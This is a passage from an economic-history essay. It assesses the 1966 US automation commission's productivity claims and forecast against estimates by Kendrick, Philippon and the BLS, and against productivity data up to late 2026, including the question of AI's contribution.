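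The gap between the 1930s and the postwar years is only a few tenths of a point, probably too small for these data to show which period had faster growth. The level of total factor productivity growth is even less certain than the ranking. Kendrick credited it with about half of the growth in national output in 1948–66. In a chapter of Lindsey's collection *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (2015), Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels used much finer measures of inputs and attributed only 20 percent of growth between 1947 and 2012 to innovation.

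### Constant percentages or constant amounts

All the estimates so far treat a constant percentage as steady progress. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, tested that assumption against a simple alternative. If A is the level of total factor productivity and t the number of years, the two rules are

constant percentage: A_t = A_0 × (1 + g)^t

constant amount: A_t = A_0 + b × t

Philippon fitted both the percentage rule and the straight line to American data for 1947–83 and used them to predict 1984–2019. The percentage rule predicted far too much growth, while the straight line came close. With the 1947 level set at 1, total factor productivity rose by about 0.0245 every year. He then ran ten-year forecasts throughout 1890–2019, updating the estimated trend with each year's figure. The percentage rule's typical error was about a quarter larger than the straight line's.

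The yearly amount changed only once in those 130 years, around 1930, and Philippon linked the change to the spread of electricity. The blog The Roots of Progress gives his date as about 1933. A follow-up by Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, *Is Growth Additive?*, also favors growth by constant amounts for the United States, even when the analysis starts by giving that rule low odds.

The choice of rule affects when growth seems to accelerate. Growth of 2.3 percent a year adds 2.3 points to an index when it is at 100 and 4.6 points when it reaches 200. Kendrick would call that steady progress, but by Philippon's rule the pace has doubled. Philippon also counts the gains from schooling as part of total factor productivity, while Bakker and colleagues remove them. When he removes them too, the yearly amounts shrink somewhat over the postwar period, so the straight line fits less well.

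If Philippon is right, total factor productivity growth should have fallen from 2.45 percent in 1947 to 1.7 percent in 1965. The commission could hardly have noticed this decline, because Kendrick's peak-to-peak rates fell in the 1950s and recovered in the 1960s, and Philippon found that the two rules fit the data for 1947–83 about equally well.

### The commission's two claims

The commission's first claim, that the pace had increased, is well supported for output per man-hour. For technical progress, the support depends on the estimate and the periods compared. Kendrick's compound rates show an increase of 0.7 points after 1948, while his trend lines show none. In the figures that Bakker and colleagues assembled, postwar growth was only 0.1 to 0.4 points faster than in 1929–41, but more than a point faster than in 1899–1919. Gordon's averages also show a large increase since the start of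 the century, but not after the war. If Field is right, technical progress was slower after the war than in the 1930s. Under Philippon's rule, the pace rose around 1930 and then held steady. The commission wrote of "recent decades", and its claim is best supported if those include years before 1920.

None of these estimates puts the main acceleration in the 1950s or 1960s, which supports the commission's second claim, against the Triple Revolution committee, that no sharp break had occurred. The claim is doubtful for the century as a whole, because Kendrick's trend rate more than doubled around 1916 and Philippon found a lasting jump around 1930, and either could count as a sharp break. But these earlier jumps strengthen the commission's case about its own time. They suggest that a large enough change in technology does show up in national productivity figures, and the figures for 1947–65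 contain no comparable jump.

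## Productivity since 1966 and the commission's forecast

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress also made a numerical forecast, in its chapter on unemployment rather than its chapter on pace. The members did not expect output per man-hour in the whole economy, including government, to grow over the next ten years "substantially faster than the 2.8 percent a year" of the postwar period. They allowed for "some moderate acceleration" in the longer run. Bowen went slightly further in his introduction, which was not part of the official report, writing that growth in the private economy "may even accelerate in the decade ahead".

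Taken literally, the forecast sets only an upper limit, and growth of 1 percent a year would have satisfied it. But the commission also used 2.8 percent as the rate it expected. It wanted to know how fast total output had to grow just to keep unemployment from rising:

required output growth = productivity growth + labor force growth − yearly fall in hours per worker

Adding 2.8 percent for productivity and 1.9 percent for the labor force, then subtracting 0.3 or 0.4 percent for the fall in hours, gives a growth rate of 4.3 or 4.4 percent. The commission rounded this to "in excess of 4 percent" and noted that the economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

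The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for the commission gave some reason to expect productivity growth below 2.8 percent a year. Workers leaving farms had been adding several tenths of a percentage point a year to national productivity growth, but fewer were left to leave. The farm workforce had fallen by 3.4 million between 1947 and 1964, and the Bureau expected it to fall by only about 0.9 million more by 1975. The Bureau also expected government employment to grow by 54 percent, and the national accounts recorded no productivity gains for government workers. A rough calculation from these projections gives productivity growth of about 2.5 or 2.6 percent a year, even with technology advancing as before.

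### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief objected to how the commission made its forecast in his December 1966 review for The New York Review of Books. He imagined a national commission on technology for horses, meeting in 1907. The number of American horses had been rising for as long as anyone could remember, and would reach twenty million in 1910. Each horse ate more oats every year, and working hours on the farm were getting shorter. The imaginary commission's staff would have extended these trends and calculated how much demand had to grow to keep more horses employed. It might even have predicted more jobs in agriculture, since the tractor had not yet appeared. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced the horses, slowly at first and then very fast.

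Official statistics would meanwhile have shown a boom in the productivity of horses. Suppose a farm works 200 acres with ten horses, or 20 acres per horse. The farmer buys a tractor, sells eight of the horses and now works 240 acres. Output per horse has risen sixfold to 120 acres, although the two remaining horses pull no harder. Output per worker can therefore rise while workers lose their jobs, and the figure does not show who receives the extra income. Leontief cared most about how technology would divide income between workers and the owners of capital, a question he thought the commission had avoided.

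The fable is a fair warning about trends, because a trend can continue only as long as its causes do. The commission could partly answer it, having found that major discoveries took many years to affect the economy. It concluded that most of those that would matter by 1976 were already in an identifiable stage of commercial development. But Leontief's horse commission could have seen a few automobiles on the roads in 1907 and recognized them as an invention to watch, without knowing how far they would spread.

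Leontief did not dispute the rates for output per man-hour, and his story about horses supports the commission's reasoning that a very large change in technology would show up in them. Output per horse soared when machines replaced horses, but output per man-hour had shown no such rise by 1965. The comparison is imperfect because horses that lost their work left the labor force, while people usually look for other jobs. If displaced machinists take jobs with low output per hour, the national average can rise slowly even while machines displace many people.

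### The ten years to 1975

The closest match to the measure in the forecast comes from the Council of Economic Advisers' *Report of the Interagency Task Force on U.S. Productivity Growth* (1976). The task force divided the gross national product, government included, by all hours worked. It corrected the rates for the business cycle and split them by source:

| Percent a year | 1956–65 | 1965–70 | 1970–73 | 1973–75 |
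|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capital per worker | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Changes in the mix of workers | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Everything else | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.01 | −0.52 |
| Output per hour | 2.61 | 2.04 | 1.83 | −0.14 |

Productivity growth was slowing almost as soon as the commission reported. Two-thirds of the decline between 1956–65 and 1965–70 came from a change in the mix of workers. The large generation born after the war was starting work, and inexperienced workers produce less. People under 25 held 16 percent of jobs in 1960 and 22 percent in 1973. These workers had all been born by 1965, and the commission called the coming growth of the labor force "predictable and dramatic". But it did not lower its productivity forecast to allow for their inexperience.

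By contrast, the task force could not explain most of the collapse in productivity growth after 1973. It suggested that the jump in energy prices had made some plant obsolete, and that environmental rules had diverted investment and closed some factories. It looked for signs of mass scrapping in firms' depreciation accounts and found little more than the usual trend. Spending on research and development had fallen from 3.0 percent of national output in 1964 to 2.3 percent, but the task force doubted that this had done much harm so far. It treated most of the slowdown as temporary and expected growth to return to between 2.0 and 2.2 percent a year in 1978–81.

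At 2.8 percent a year, output per man-hour would have risen by 32 percent in the ten years after 1965. By the task force's rates, it rose by less than 17 percent, or about 1.5 percent a year. The commission was right that productivity growth would not rise sharply, but taken as a forecast, its figure was 1.3 percentage points too high. That error is as large as the entire postwar acceleration the commission had reported for the private economy. Differences in method account for a little of the gap, since the task force put growth at only 2.6 percent a year for 1956–65.

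Those who had predicted a leap in productivity growth did worse than the commission. The Triple Revolution committee and Keyserling had expected the high rates of the early 1960s at least to persist. The whole debate was about whether growth would hold steady or speed up. The commission's evidence of long delays between discovery and use was a reason to doubt a sudden acceleration, but it did not help predict a slowdown.

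### The slump, the revival and the weak years

A single official series covers most of the time since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* deals with private nonfarm business, which leaves out farms and government. It therefore avoids both the effect of farm migration and the problem of measuring what government produces. (The columns do not always add up, because of rounding.)

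| Percent a year | 1948–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–81 | 1981–97 | 1997–2005 | 2005–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capital per worker | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes in the mix of workers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The average for 1960–73 hides the weakening of the late 1960s, but the drop after 1973 is unmistakable. Total factor productivity stopped growing for eight years. If a sharp break means a sudden, lasting change in the measured rate of technical progress, one occurred within the ten years the commission considered, but it was a slowdown, which nobody was discussing. It is less certain that technology itself stalled, since the measure also reflects higher energy prices and anything else that makes labor and capital less effective.

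The task force had blamed slow growth in capital per worker for much of the slowdown, but these figures also cast doubt on that explanation. In the Bureau's series, capital contributed slightly more in 1973–81 than before. The two sources count capital differently, and the task force included housing. But if the later figures are right, weak investment can hardly be the main cause.

The energy explanation has a problem too, because productivity growth did not recover after oil prices collapsed in 1986. For nonfarm business, a slightly broader group that includes government enterprises, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* gives 1.2 percent a year for 1973–79, 1.4 for 1979–90 and 1.5 for 1990–95. The recovery the task force expected did not arrive either. Businesses were buying computers throughout these years, and in 1987 Robert Solow, the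 former commission member, wrote in a *New York Times* book review that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Productivity growth revived in the second half of the 1990s. The yearly gain rose from 1.1 percent in 1995 to 3.8 percent in 1999 and peaked at 4.3 percent in 2002 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor productivity growth*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) noted that people often credit heavy investment and better technology, and its breakdown fits both. Capital added 0.6 points more to yearly growth in 1997–2005 than in 1981–97, and total factor productivity added 1 point more. Output per hour grew 3.3 percent a year, faster than in either of the early postwar periods. This could be called the commission's longer-run "moderate acceleration," though it came three decades later, after a long slump, and lasted less than ten years.

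Productivity growth had fallen back to 1.1 percent by 2006, two years before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the decline, though it may well have prolonged it. Growth in capital services, the flow of work that firms get from their buildings and equipment, fell from 4.7 percent a year in 1990–2000 to 2.3 percent in 2007–18, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But slower growth in total factor productivity accounted for about two-thirds of the slowdown after 2005. Over the business cycle from 2007 to 2019, output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 1.4 percent a year, compared with the bureau's average of 2.1 percent for 1947–2019.

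### Growth in 2026 and the question of AI

On November 5, 2026, the Bureau reported that output per hour in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Harrington gave the same figure for 1960–63, and the Council declined to use it in 1966. The actual gain in the quarter was about 0.9 percent, which would compound to 3.6 percent over a full year. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). That is well above the 2007–19 rate but no higher than the average since 1947.

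Al-Eqtisadiah's *The Economy's "Secret Recipe"* (2026), a Saudi newspaper article that relays a MarketWatch report, suggested that the AI revolution might start a period of faster growth, and cited the rise in American productivity over the past few years as evidence.

The economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) explained the recent figures without mentioning AI. Output had grown strongly, and Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics pointed out that total hours were rising less than in earlier years because hiring was weak and the labor force was growing slowly. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo doubted that workers were benefiting much, since wages were not keeping up with inflation. Her doubt is close to Leontief's worry about who gets the gains.

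Martin's account is correct but does not identify the cause, because strong output and slow growth in hours raise productivity by definition. AI could be one reason firms produced more with little hiring, but so could better management, new equipment or busier staff. The timing is some evidence against attributing all of the growth to AI. Marketplace describes productivity growth as strong for most of the period since the pandemic, and part of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

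The commission's contemporaries had to decide whether they were seeing a new trend or an ordinary recovery, and the same doubt applies here. Output per hour rose by 3.6 percent in 2009 and 3.4 percent in 2010, around the end of a severe recession, but those gains did not begin a trend, and growth averaged only 0.7 percent over the next five years.

A simple calculation shows how long one might have to wait. If yearly rates scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s, an average over n years has a standard error of

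s / √n

In 2006–18 the yearly productivity growth rates had a standard deviation of about 1.06 points. If the underlying rate has risen from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, it would take (2 × 1.06 / 0.7)², or about nine, years of data for the 0.7-point difference to be twice the standard error. A rise to 2.8 percent, twice the old rate, would take only two or three years. The calculation treats each year as independent, and 2009 and 2010 account for most of the variation. Without those two years, the smaller rise would also take about two years to detect, but the calculation has to allow for unusual years like these. A moderate effect of AI could therefore stay hidden in the national figures for some time, while a very large one should show up fairly soon.

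The gains were also uneven across the economy, with manufacturing productivity growing at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter. Weak manufacturing growth was evidence against a leap in productivity in 1965, but it is weaker evidence in 2026, when much of the use of AI is in office work and programming. A better test would be whether productivity growth has increased most in the service industries that use AI most heavily, which the quarterly totals don't show.

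The quarterly estimates are also revised. In early September, Newsroom America reported the Bureau's estimate of productivity growth for the second quarter of 2026 as 1.4 percent. Two months later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) listed the previous quarter's growth as 2.1 percent, an apparent revision of 0.7 points. A change of that size in one quarter's annual rate moves growth over the full year by less than 0.2 points, so revisions affect the yearly figure less than the quarterly one.

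Revisions also change longer averages. In 2009 the Bureau put growth in nonfarm business at 2.5 percent a year for 1995–2000 and 1.7 percent for 2005–08. Its later yearly figures imply about 2.8 and 1.3 percent, so the revival now looks stronger and the slowdown after it deeper. A turning point can stay hidden for years until the data are revised. In August, Common Dreams (2007) reported that new government data had lowered estimated productivity growth over the previous three years to 1.5 percent a year, the same rate as in the slump of 1973–95. Earlier official figures had shown the economy growing much faster.
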